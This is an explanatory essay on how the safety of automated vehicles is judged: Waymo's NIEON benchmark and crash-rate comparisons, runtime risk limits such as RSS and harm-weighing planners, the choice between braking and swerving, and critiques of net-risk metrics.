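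Waymo cites reconstructed fatal crashes as evidence that NIEON is a demanding benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues (2022) simulated such crashes with NIEON in place of the driver who had to respond to the other's mistake. Kusano and colleagues report that NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk. In a related study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, researchers put Waymo's own software in the simulated car. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results do not show whether NIEON or Waymo's software drove better, because the 84% refers to injury risk and the 82% to collisions.

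Reconstructions like these have a built-in bias, because they include only crashes that a human driver failed to avoid. They can show that an attentive driver or a computer would have done better in those cases, but not whether the computer would have crashed in situations that human drivers handled safely.

### How the test scores a collision

Waymo keeps two scores, the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events. A serious-injury event is a collision in which the predicted chance of a severe injury (grade 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale) reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

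The ADS has to do at least as well as NIEON on both scores in each group of similar scenarios. For San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The ADS passed the test, which also compared the totals for all vehicle conflicts and for all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

The injury score only partly solves the problem of judging collisions that no manoeuvre can prevent. When the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, NIEON might hit them at 46 km/h and a car that reacts faster might hit them at 36 km/h. Both would get the same collision score. The car would do better on the injury score only if the threshold lies between those speeds. The 2025 criteria also refer to comparing the likelihood of injury, which could capture the difference.

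Waymo also sees little use in collecting many scenarios where NIEON cannot avoid a collision. Kusano and colleagues reason that the ADS would have the same outcome as NIEON, so extra cases would not change the result. This is right if nobody could avoid the collision and the score counts only collisions. But a car that reacts faster than NIEON may avoid some of these collisions and reduce the impact speed in others. The test therefore gives little weight to cases where a fast reaction can save a life.

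One result from the San Francisco and Phoenix tests shows that interpreting the scores takes judgement. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the group still met the criterion. A rule against any increase in collisions could have led the engineers back towards software that passed close to pedestrians. However, outsiders have to trust that Waymo would examine a favourable result just as carefully.

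The same episode points to a limit of the benchmark. When the software slowed the car earlier, NIEON also began its evasive action at a different time, which suggests that NIEON starts from the situation the ADS has created. If so, when a car approaches a crowded crossing too fast, NIEON starts at the same excessive speed, and the comparison does not reveal the mistake. In BMW's simulation of the partly blocked lane, speed before the emergency had the biggest influence on injuries.

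The comparison also depends on the simulator. Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software, and the simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track. These checks use soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists because the car may hit them. The checks therefore provide less evidence about high-speed conflicts between vehicles, some of which engineers can only simulate because they are too dangerous to stage.

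The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so Waymo cannot convert a pass into a crash rate. The test also leaves out broken sensors and conflicts that the ADS itself starts, which Waymo covers with other methods.

### Predicted crashes and rare dangers

To assess predicted collision risk, Waymo estimates a crash rate by combining real collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service with simulations of what could have happened. If a test driver takes over, for example, engineers can simulate the next few seconds to see whether the ADS would have crashed. They calculate collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare these rates with human rates for similar driving. They also check whether the new release is better than earlier ones and how it behaves in particular kinds of interaction.

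Since this evidence comes from ordinary driving, common situations automatically count for more than rare ones. But the most severe crashes are so rare that the predicted rate depends heavily on simulation. If simulated pedestrians jump back more readily than real ones, the predicted rate will be too low.

A separate criterion therefore deals with high-severity risks. Waymo lists foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, checks how well its tests cover them, and examines how the ADS performs in them, including when it starts the conflict itself. It also tracks how often new dangerous scenarios are found. If engineers still find new ones every week, many more probably exist. A falling rate suggests that few remain, but only if the search stays as broad as before, because the rate also falls when the cars keep driving the same streets.

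Kusano and colleagues give a limited example of such a search, though for collision avoidance testing rather than the high-severity criterion. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, they reviewed 419 simulated collisions from test drives, all in conflicts that another road user had started. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of the collisions (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not foreseen. They added the missing scenarios, but a quarter is a large share to find missing after years of driving in the Phoenix suburbs.

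The criterion for vulnerable road users draws on all the others. Waymo collects notable encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, looks for clusters, and considers how often its cars meet such people. The final assessment is qualitative, so reviewers can notice, for instance, that several minor incidents in different tests all involve scooters leaving a crosswalk, even if no single test has enough of them to cause a failure.

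### Crash rates in driverless service

Once a fleet is large enough, its crashes can show whether Waymo's predictions were right. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and was the first study of a driverless service to draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries and airbag deployments. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries. The biggest improvement was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes. For intersection crashes that set off an airbag, the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 76% to 98%. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

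Waymo has since extended the comparison with much the same methods, though the newest figures have not themselves gone through peer review. In September 2026, Waymo published results up to the end of June, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo's percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at human rates | Reduction | 95% interval |
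|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals here reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but take the human rates as exact, so they leave out errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of how many crashes people fail to report. The last row is based on only three crashes, but human drivers would have had so many more that chance alone cannot explain the difference.

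The figures provide little evidence about deaths because Waymo has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone, and it does not report one. Every row includes fatal crashes, so a vehicle that killed many people could not look safe by causing few other injuries. But a 95% reduction in serious and fatal crashes together is not evidence of a 95% reduction in deaths.

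The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault, and Waymo's mix of crashes differs from that of human drivers. Rear-end crashes, including those in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, are the most common type and account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Their rate is 48% below the human rate, while the rate of crashes between vehicles at intersections is 96% below. Collision avoidance testing, which Waymo uses as a release test, gives the least information about rear-end crashes. Its collision score leaves out impacts to the rear of the car, and Waymo does not estimate whether hard braking will cause the driver behind to hit it.

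### Objections to Waymo's benchmarks and targets

Waymo designed NIEON, chose its response times and ran the tests, so the benchmark may favor its car. Waymo has published the method, and giving NIEON the best evasive action makes the comparison harder for the car. But Waymo has not said which percentile of human drivers its intercepts correspond to, and that percentile largely determines how hard the test is.

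Outsiders can check crash rates more easily. Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, and the human rates come from police records and public mileage data. Waymo also publishes the files that researchers need to repeat its calculations. In Waymo's post of June 2026, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute praises the attention to differences between the two kinds of data. The open data are a stronger safeguard than her comment, which Waymo chose to publish.

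Waymo makes choices that affect the result. It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It also gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its taxis drive most, which is reasonable because a taxi spends more time on busy streets. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about driving there.

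Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles per mile, so the human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, and police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Critics who use the number of human crashes per mile make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

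Two other approaches avoid some of these choices. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re worked together on the insurance study, so it is not fully independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the regulator, so it needs no mileage data. Its results for intersections point in the same direction as Waymo's, but the mix of crash types cannot show whether there are fewer crashes overall.

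Another complaint is that average human drivers are too low a standard, since they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that its cars share the road with these drivers, so the comparison shows how the service changes road safety today. Waymo cannot use NIEON for this comparison because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, or how often they crash in that state. It needs both benchmarks because they measure different things.

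Leaving out the targets is harder to defend. Favarò and colleagues name the criteria but publish neither the pass marks nor the crash rates that a release must meet. They argue that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. They also say Waymo fixes or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which would stop staff from lowering a target after seeing a poor result. The rule is sound, but an outsider cannot check whether Waymo follows it or whether the targets were strict to begin with. Waymo could let an independent assessor see the targets without publishing them.

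### What a pass can hide

A car can do well on average and still do badly in one group of scenarios. Waymo therefore requires a pass in each group, so better reactions to cars cannot make up for worse reactions to pedestrians. The groups are still broad. One combines vehicles turning left across the car's path, vehicles turning right, and vehicles driving straight across. With 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, the average group has about 370, and a car that does worse than NIEON in 20 left-turn scenarios can make up for it by doing better in 20 others in the same group.

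Kusano and colleagues accept some losses to NIEON because no car could beat it in every variation, especially when NIEON gets the best of three manoeuvres. They are right that a rule against any single loss would reject every release. But because the scenarios are not weighted by frequency, the score also depends on how many variations engineers happened to write. Twenty losses in a common situation count the same as twenty in a very rare one. The high-severity review and the investigation of single events can catch such a weakness if reviewers look at the right cases. Even with better grouping, a low average may be unfair to the people it leaves at risk.

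The crash record has a similar problem because it combines many versions of the software. A new version could be worse at something the old ones did well, and hundreds of millions of earlier miles would hide the decline for a while. Waymo replies that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also pool versions, and even manufacturers. Splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes per version to compare.

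The difference between Waymo's last two updates gives a rough estimate of its recent performance. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, its totals rose by 50.7 million miles and about 27 injury crashes. Human rates would have added about 161 injury crashes over that distance, so the reduction for the quarter was about 83%, close to the long-run figure. The total of serious crashes did not rise, while human rates would have added about 8. This is still compatible with a true reduction of only about 54%, and later police reports could change the count. Even a full quarter of driving by the entire fleet therefore provides little evidence of whether a new version has become worse at avoiding the most serious crashes.

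Waymo evaluates a new release mainly by testing the software itself. It reruns the collision avoidance scenarios on each candidate, introduces the release in stages and watches for differences from its predictions. To predict crash rates, it also uses data from earlier versions that it considers still relevant, though Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that such data can give less confidence. The record of past versions is good evidence that Waymo's process has worked so far, but it is weaker evidence about a new release the more that release differs from them.

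## Putting risk limits inside the driving decision

BMW and Waymo check the vehicle against their acceptance criteria before release, but those criteria do not determine how fast the car should pass a particular row of parked vans at dusk. Some researchers want the decision policy to apply such a criterion while the car is driving, so that an acceptable injury rate limits the speeds and paths available at each moment.

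In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2026) turn limits on accidents, injuries and deaths into constraints on speed and path, an approach they call precautionary safety. The car cannot predict which pedestrian is about to step out, so it drives according to a rough estimate of how often pedestrians do.

The calculation has four steps:

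1. The car builds a picture of its surroundings and its own condition, such as how far its sensors can see in the rain and how hard its brakes can work.
2. It adds statistics about dangers it cannot see, such as how often people step into the road on this kind of street.
3. For a planned speed and a planned emergency response, it estimates the probability of injury at each level of severity.
4. It compares the results with the permitted frequencies. If one is too high, it changes the speed or the emergency response and calculates again.

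A car that monitors its own condition can cope with some faults by driving differently. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) considers a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s². This is dangerous with a human driver, who expects the brakes to do more. An automated car that has detected the fault can slow down and leave larger gaps, so that it rarely needs to brake harder than that.

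### A pedestrian ahead and a car behind

Gyllenhammar and colleagues demonstrate their framework in a simulation with a jaywalking pedestrian ahead and another car following behind. Hard braking may spare the pedestrian but cause a rear-end collision. The simulation showed a safety benefit from setting risk limits at several levels of injury. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, describes a similar case in which the strength of the emergency braking affects how fast the car may drive. When nobody is behind it, the car can brake harder and avoid pedestrians more efficiently.

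It matters to set limits for more than one level of injury severity. Suppose a pedestrian steps out once every 1,000 hours, and the limits are one severe injury per 100,000 hours and one light injury per 10,000 hours. The car may then cause a severe injury in at most 1% of these encounters and a light injury in at most 10%.

| Speed and emergency response | Severe injury | Light injury | Meets both limits |
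|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, hard braking, car close behind | 0.8% | 14% | No |
| 50 km/h, gentle braking, car close behind | 2% | 8% | No |
| 40 km/h, hard braking, car close behind | 0.3% | 9% | Yes |
| 50 km/h, hard braking, nobody behind | 0.8% | 6% | Yes |

The car must slow to 40 km/h when another car is close behind, but may drive at 50 km/h when the road behind is empty. A limit on severe injuries alone would have allowed 50 km/h with hard braking in both situations, and too many people would have suffered light injuries.

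BMW's engineers also found that a lower speed was the best remedy for the partly blocked lane, but they set the speed cap during development. A car that calculates its own cap doesn't have to drive slowly where the danger is absent, but its safety case then depends on the calculation being right on every street. If pedestrians on one street step out once in 100 hours, the permitted shares there fall to 0.1% and 1%, and no row in the table meets either limit. A car with the old statistic would still calculate that 50 km/h was acceptable and drive at that speed.

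An average limit also lets the car concentrate its risk. A car that poses almost no danger for 59 minutes could use the whole hour's allowance in the remaining minute, at 60 times the permitted rate. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) suggests that developers can supplement the fleet-wide limit with limits for specific situations.

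This kind of safety case is still incomplete. Nobody has yet shown how to build a perception system that reliably reports its own uncertainty, especially one that uses machine learning. Researchers have applied the method to a few kinds of accident and still have to extend it to the rest. The full calculation requires too much computation to run while driving, so the car needs a simplified version, and how to build one is an open question.

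Engineers can do part of the risk calculation in advance. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique that estimates the probability of a rare crash by breaking it into a series of more likely steps. If one in ten simulated runs becomes somewhat dangerous, and one in ten of those becomes more dangerous still, six such steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. In simulated cut-ins, the technique gave injury probabilities comparable to those from ordinary random sampling, using less than a thousandth of the runs.

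### Calculating risk fast enough

A car that limits its risk while driving has to recalculate that risk many times a second. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity, which they calculate by multiplying the probability of each possible collision by its severity and adding up the results.

The method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles because software can quickly check whether two circles touch. The circles extend slightly beyond the vehicle's real outline, so the method overestimates the probability of a collision. Each pair of circles has its own severity, so a hit on the driver's door can count for more than one on the rear bumper. On a laptop, one estimate took 0.26 milliseconds with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 with three.

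Tolksdorf and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time planning, but that depends on how many estimates the planner needs. Each estimate covers one other road user at one instant, so a planner that checks 100 paths at 30 instants each needs 3,000 estimates for a single other car. With three circles per vehicle, these take 1.3 seconds unless the planner runs them in parallel or rules out most paths beforehand.

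The severity formula is a bigger problem for a safety case. It adds the squares of the two speeds for a head-on collision and subtracts one from the other for a rear-end collision. If the cars travel at 15 and 5 m/s, the formula rates the head-on crash only 25% more severe, before any weighting for the point of impact. But the energy the cars absorb depends on the square of their closing speed, which is 20 m/s head-on and 10 m/s from behind, so they absorb four times as much in the head-on crash. Tolksdorf and colleagues present the formula as an example and recommend trying more accurate ones. If a developer used this one unchanged, the car would accept too high a risk of a head-on crash.

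The method also assumes that the car's own motion is known exactly, and that errors in the estimates of another vehicle's position, heading and speed are independent. But one bad sensor reading can distort all three estimates. The method produces a weighted energy, which developers would still have to convert into a probability of injury before comparing it with an acceptance criterion.

Finally, someone has to choose the risk threshold. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which describes an architecture for dealing with performance insufficiencies, uses a run-time risk threshold of 0.25 in its tests. According to the paper, this value approximates the experimenter's subjective feeling of unreasonable risk. That is good enough to test an architecture, but a manufacturer would need to derive the threshold from its acceptance criterion.

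### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Other engineers prefer to keep probabilities out of the driving decision. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that software can check at every moment. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* explains that people still interpret "dangerous situations", "proper response" and "blame" in their own ways, and that driving many test miles does not settle what these terms mean. RSS therefore defines each term mathematically.

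The best-known rule sets the safe distance to the vehicle ahead:

safe distance = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car keeps accelerating at rate a until it responds, then brakes at b_min, the least braking it is guaranteed to apply. The safe distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, or zero if the result is negative.

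With both cars at 50 km/h, a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the safe distance is about 23 metres. If the developer assumes the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to 9 metres. In this example, the developer's assumption about braking therefore affects the safe distance more than anything the car measures.

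The proof is short. As long as the gap is larger than the safe distance, the rear car may drive freely. When the gap shrinks to that distance, the rear car must respond by braking at b_min or harder. The formula allows for the worst braking by the car ahead, so the rear car stops in time. RSS has similar rules for crossing traffic, merging and hidden pedestrians. If all road users followed them, and the assumptions held, they would never collide. If only the automated car follows them, the proof shows that it will not be to blame for a collision, as RSS defines blame, but other drivers can still hit it.

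Each assumption can fail in ordinary traffic:

- The front car may stop faster than b_max if it runs into something.
- The rear car may not reach b_min on an icy road.
- The sensors may be wrong. If the front car is travelling at 40 km/h and the sensors report 50, the car in the example keeps a gap about 4 metres too short.

The sensors may also miss a road user completely, and then the car has no distance to check. In *PURSS*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues point out that RSS relies on perfect perception, but perception always involves some uncertainty. They propose a version of RSS that takes this uncertainty into account.

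To always be able to stop for a hidden pedestrian who steps out 3 metres ahead, a car must pass parked vans at no more than about 18 km/h, assuming it starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows at 8 m/s². *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) examines this kind of situation and warns that slower automated vehicles can disrupt traffic and lose the acceptance of other road users. Developers therefore assume that people behave reasonably, and the standard IEEE 2846 stresses the importance of such assumptions in safety models. But Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren object that a car may be unsafe if it counts on others to follow the rules. Their method would instead use data on how often people break them.

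RSS can still serve as one line of argument in a quantified safety case. The proof rules out a large class of planning mistakes, and developers can test whether the software follows the rules. They then have to estimate, without help from RSS, how often each assumption fails and how many injuries follow.

### Planners that weigh harm

Unlike the RSS rules, which define the situations a car should stay out of, a harm-weighing planner ranks paths that could each injure someone. It generates many paths, predicts where other road users may be, and calculates the probability of hitting each of them on each path. It then estimates the harm from factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, and the estimate is higher for people who have no car body to protect them. The risk to each person is the probability multiplied by the harm.

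Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner of this kind, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The planner combines five principles: reduce the total risk, prioritize the person worst off, treat people equally, take responsibility for the danger into account, and keep every risk below a maximum. The developer sets how much weight each principle gets.

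An invented example shows how the weights affect the choice of path. Path A exposes a pedestrian to a risk of 0.04 and the passenger to none. Path B exposes the pedestrian to a risk of 0.02 and the passenger to 0.03. Path A has the lower total risk, 0.04 against 0.05, but path B is better for the person worst off, whose risk is 0.03 instead of 0.04. In the same traffic, a planner that uses only these two principles picks A when the total has more than half the weight and B when it has less.

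Geisslinger and colleagues tested their principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Such simulations can show how a set of weights moves risk from one group to another, but not whether the weights are acceptable or whether the predicted probabilities would match real traffic.

The maximum acceptable risk is the closest thing in the planner to an acceptance criterion, but there is no agreed figure for it. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that society already sets such limits implicitly, since a speed limit trades some safety for faster traffic. They would use today's level of safety with human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to demand much more safety from automated cars.

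The limit also stops constraining the planner's choice when a collision is unavoidable. The planner sorts paths into levels of validity and must choose from the highest level available. If a path within the limit exists, the planner cannot take one that exceeds it. But when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, every path may exceed the limit. The planner must then choose from a lower level, based on the weights and the estimates of harm.

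### Braking or swerving

Steering can avoid collisions that braking cannot. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a truck blocking the road at a T-junction. On a dry road, they tried 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision. Braking alone avoided the truck in 45% of them, and planners that could also steer avoided it in 81%. Steering also cut the average impact speed from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. When the collision was 0.7 seconds away or less, though, steering avoided it in at most 27% of cases.

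The comparison may understate how well braking works. According to the paper's stopping formula, a car at 60 km/h on a dry road can stop if it has 0.85 seconds before the collision. But in the simulations, braking alone never avoided the truck above about 56 km/h, so the simulated braking must have been weaker or later than the formula assumes. The combinations, like Waymo's test scenarios, are also not weighted by how often they occur, so 81% is not the share of real emergencies that steering would solve.

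Arab and colleagues also list ways an evasive manoeuvre can itself cause harm. The car may swerve when there is no hazard and lose control, start too late and meet oncoming traffic, or straighten out before it has cleared the obstacle. Their simulations assume that the car has detected the truck and the lane. They vary speed, time to collision, road grip and gap width, but not whether anyone is in the gap.

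The possibility of a sensor error can reverse the decision. Suppose a car will hit a pedestrian even if it brakes as hard as it can, and the impact has a 0.10 chance of causing serious injury. Swerving into the next lane avoids the pedestrian. The sensors report that lane as clear, but they have a probability q of being wrong. If somebody is there, swerving has a 0.6 chance of seriously injuring them. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.10 for braking and 0.6 × q for swerving, so swerving is better only if q is below 1/6, or about 17%.

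This test may be harder to pass than it sounds. Suppose the next lane is occupied in 30% of such emergencies, and the sensors miss the occupant one time in five but never report an empty lane as occupied. Out of 100 emergencies, the lane is then empty in 70 and wrongly judged clear in 6, so q is 6/76, or about 8%. Swerving causes 0.047 expected serious injuries, less than half as many as braking. At dusk the sensors might miss half of the occupants. The lane is then wrongly judged clear in 15 emergencies, q rises to 15/85, or about 18%, and braking becomes the better choice. If the car still uses the daytime value of q, it swerves and does more harm than it prevents.

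A safety case therefore has to show that the car's estimate of q is reliable in the moments when it would swerve. If the sensors report a clear lane in just 17 independent cases and are right every time, developers can be 95% confident that q is below 1/6. But those cases have to match the conditions of an emergency, which makes them much harder to find. In ordinary driving, the car can watch the next lane for several seconds. In an emergency, it may have only a few tenths of a second, while hard braking tilts its sensors. The van that hid the pedestrian may also have hidden a cyclist. Developers can stage some of these conditions on a track, but they have to guess how often each occurs.

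The car can also be wrong that a pedestrian is in danger. If half of these alarms are false, and braking for a false alarm injures nobody, the expected harm from braking falls to 0.05 and q has to be below 1/12. Swerving for a false alarm can still seriously injure someone.

Even with a perfect estimate, swerving moves risk from the pedestrian to someone who was safe. The calculation above gives both people equal weight. If the developer gives an injury to the person in the next lane double weight, swerving is better only when q is below 1/12, and with triple weight the limit is 1/18. At the daytime value of 8%, the car therefore swerves with double weight but brakes with triple weight, so the developer must justify the weight as well as the estimate in the safety case. IATSS's Japanese *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles* prioritize a bystander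 over someone who has dashed into the road, but such rules raise legal and ethical questions.

### A fixed rule or the least expected harm

A developer can avoid this calculation by having the car always brake in its lane. The safety case then has to show that the car detects the pedestrian, brakes promptly and stays in its lane. Engineers can measure all three on a test track with a soft mannequin. They don't need to estimate q or choose a weight for the person in the next lane. Other drivers can also predict what the car will do, which helps the driver behind.

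Harm minimisation needs far more evidence than the fixed rule. Testing the fixed rule with ten values each for speed, distance and grip takes 1,000 combinations. If the harm-minimising planner also uses the position, speed, type and visibility of a road user in the next lane, ten values for each of these raise the total to 10 million. A tiny change in q can also change the planner's choice. The car swerves at q = 0.16 and brakes at q = 0.17. If the estimate of q fluctuates between these values during the manoeuvre, the car may abandon a swerve halfway, which is one of the dangers that Arab and colleagues list.

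The fixed rule of always braking fails to prevent some injuries that a good swerve would avoid. With the daytime numbers, 1,000 such emergencies lead to 100 serious injuries if the car always brakes and 47 if it always swerves when the lane looks clear. A manufacturer that chooses the fixed rule has to explain why it accepts the 53 additional injuries. It could reasonably answer that it cannot yet show that the figure of 47 is correct. With the dusk numbers, the same swerves would lead to 106 serious injuries.

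One intermediate option is RSS, which requires the car to evade a collision if it can do so without causing another. This rules out trading one person's injury for someone else's. In practice, the car could brake by default and swerve only when a separate check finds the next lane clear with a wide margin, say q below 1/20. Developers would need 59 correct cases instead of 17 for the same confidence, and the car would miss some useful swerves. The remaining swerves would still have a lower expected harm than braking, even with an injury in the next lane counted at up to three times its normal weight.

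The safety argument by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren allows for a checker of this kind, which accepts or rejects the paths that another program proposes. A checker needs less computing than a planner that searches for the best path under all the limits, although the planner could come closer to the best result. For swerving, a checker seems the better choice at present, because engineers can test a simple refusal more thoroughly than a ranking of harms. However, it protects someone in the next lane, such as a cyclist, only if it can detect them when the planner has not, and it may miss them too if it uses the same sensors.

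## Duties that a low average risk does not meet

A car that refuses a doubtful swerve can put a bystander's safety ahead of the lowest average harm. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, of the University of Miami's law school, argue that all of a car's driving should meet duties that a low average risk does not satisfy. They agree that a self-driving car should cause less harm than human drivers, but they also want it not to drive negligently, shift risk onto vulnerable people or keep causing harm that its maker could reasonably prevent.

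They object to relying on net risk, the total of all harm, as a positive risk balance usually does.

### How a good total can mislead

Some of their objections concern measurement. In Pennsylvania, deaths per mile are about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. A car twice as deadly as human drivers on the safest roads would therefore look 60% safer than human drivers on the most dangerous roads.

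Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a car's other safety features hide the risk that its automated driving adds. Suppose average cars, many of them old, have 100 crashes over a certain distance. A new model with automatic emergency braking has 80 when a person drives it and 90 when the computer does. Its maker can truthfully claim 10% fewer crashes than average, even though switching on the computer adds 12.5%. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off. They expect the problem mainly in systems that a driver has to supervise. Waymo's insurance results suggest that its driverless taxis do not depend on such a subsidy, since their advantage over recent cars with modern driver assistance was almost as large as their advantage over cars in general.

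Koopman and Widen also argued that nobody could yet measure the effect on deaths. US drivers had about one death per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies each claimed to have driven one to three million miles. Waymo's 271 million miles have weakened this objection but not removed it.

Better data and fairer comparisons can solve these problems, but even a perfectly measured total leaves out who gets hurt and why. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and all the remaining ones happen because the cars roll through stop signs. Both fleets have an excellent total, but each has an obvious defect for the manufacturer to fix.

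### Negligence, risk transfer and avoidable harm

Negligence means failing to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Koopman and Widen want to apply this standard to the computer driving the car and hold the manufacturer responsible. They describe a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk while its owner sleeps, as the manufacturer had invited him to do in its advertising. A human driver who did the same would probably be guilty of negligence, and they argue that having saved 1,000 lives would not excuse the death.

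This is a good argument about who should be held responsible for the crash, but it does not settle whether the fleet should be on the road. A court can hold the manufacturer liable for one death without deciding that its other 10,000 cars must stop driving. Any large fleet will eventually do something that would be negligent in a person, so an absolute ban on such driving would rule out every self-driving car. Koopman and Widen ask only that negligent driving be vanishingly rare, but they give no figure.

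Developers can test part of this duty. If the car makes a full stop at all 10,000 stop signs in a representative sample, they can be 95% confident that it fails to stop fully at fewer than 3 in 10,000. Other parts depend on judgement. A careful driver may cross a solid line to get past a broken-down truck, and a court may have to decide afterwards whether that was reasonable.

The duty not to shift risk protects any recognizable group that would be worse off with self-driving cars than with human drivers. Koopman and Widen mention several such groups, including road workers, children, elderly people, cyclists, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. They also think risk is shifted from future road users to present ones when a company releases an immature car on the grounds that engineers will learn from its early crashes how to build a safer one. The people who bear that risk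 may never benefit from the safer car.

Developers can test for such transfers by comparing each group's injury rate around self-driving cars with its rate around human drivers. They need to know how much each group walks, cycles or drives near the cars, because a rise in cyclists' injuries may only mean that more people are cycling.

The duty to end avoidable harm applies when similar crashes keep happening and a reasonable change would prevent them. Koopman and Widen's example is a series of crashes at emergency scenes, where public pressure forces a software update before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse. They rely mainly on what the public will accept, which is a weaker basis than what the manufacturer owes people. But there is also a moral reason for the duty, because a company that knows the cause of the crashes and has an affordable remedy is choosing to let more of them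 happen if it leaves the software unchanged.

The federal road safety regulator in the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), already works in a similar way, mostly pursuing recalls of particular features. Tesla, for example, recalled cars that did not come to a full stop at stop signs. According to Koopman and Widen, banning a whole vehicle because of its overall crash rate would dramatically expand the regulator's usual approach.

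### Fewer deaths, but more among pedestrians

An invented example shows how the criteria differ. In one year, human drivers in a region cause 100 deaths, 80 among people in cars and 20 among pedestrians. Automated cars then replace these drivers. Deaths in cars fall to 40 because drunk and tired driving ends, but pedestrian deaths rise to 30 because the cars detect pedestrians poorly after dark. Total deaths fall by 30%, but if people walk as much as before, the risk to pedestrians rises by half.

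| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance for all deaths together | Pass | 70 is less than 100 |
| GAMAB | Pass | Taken as a whole, the new system is safer |
| BMW's criterion with a safety factor of 2 | Reject | 2 × 70 is more than 100 |
| ALARP | Depends | Is there a reasonable way to prevent more of the 70 deaths? |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Depends | How many pedestrians share the 10 extra deaths? |
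| Today's level as the limit for each group | Reject | 30 is more than 20 |
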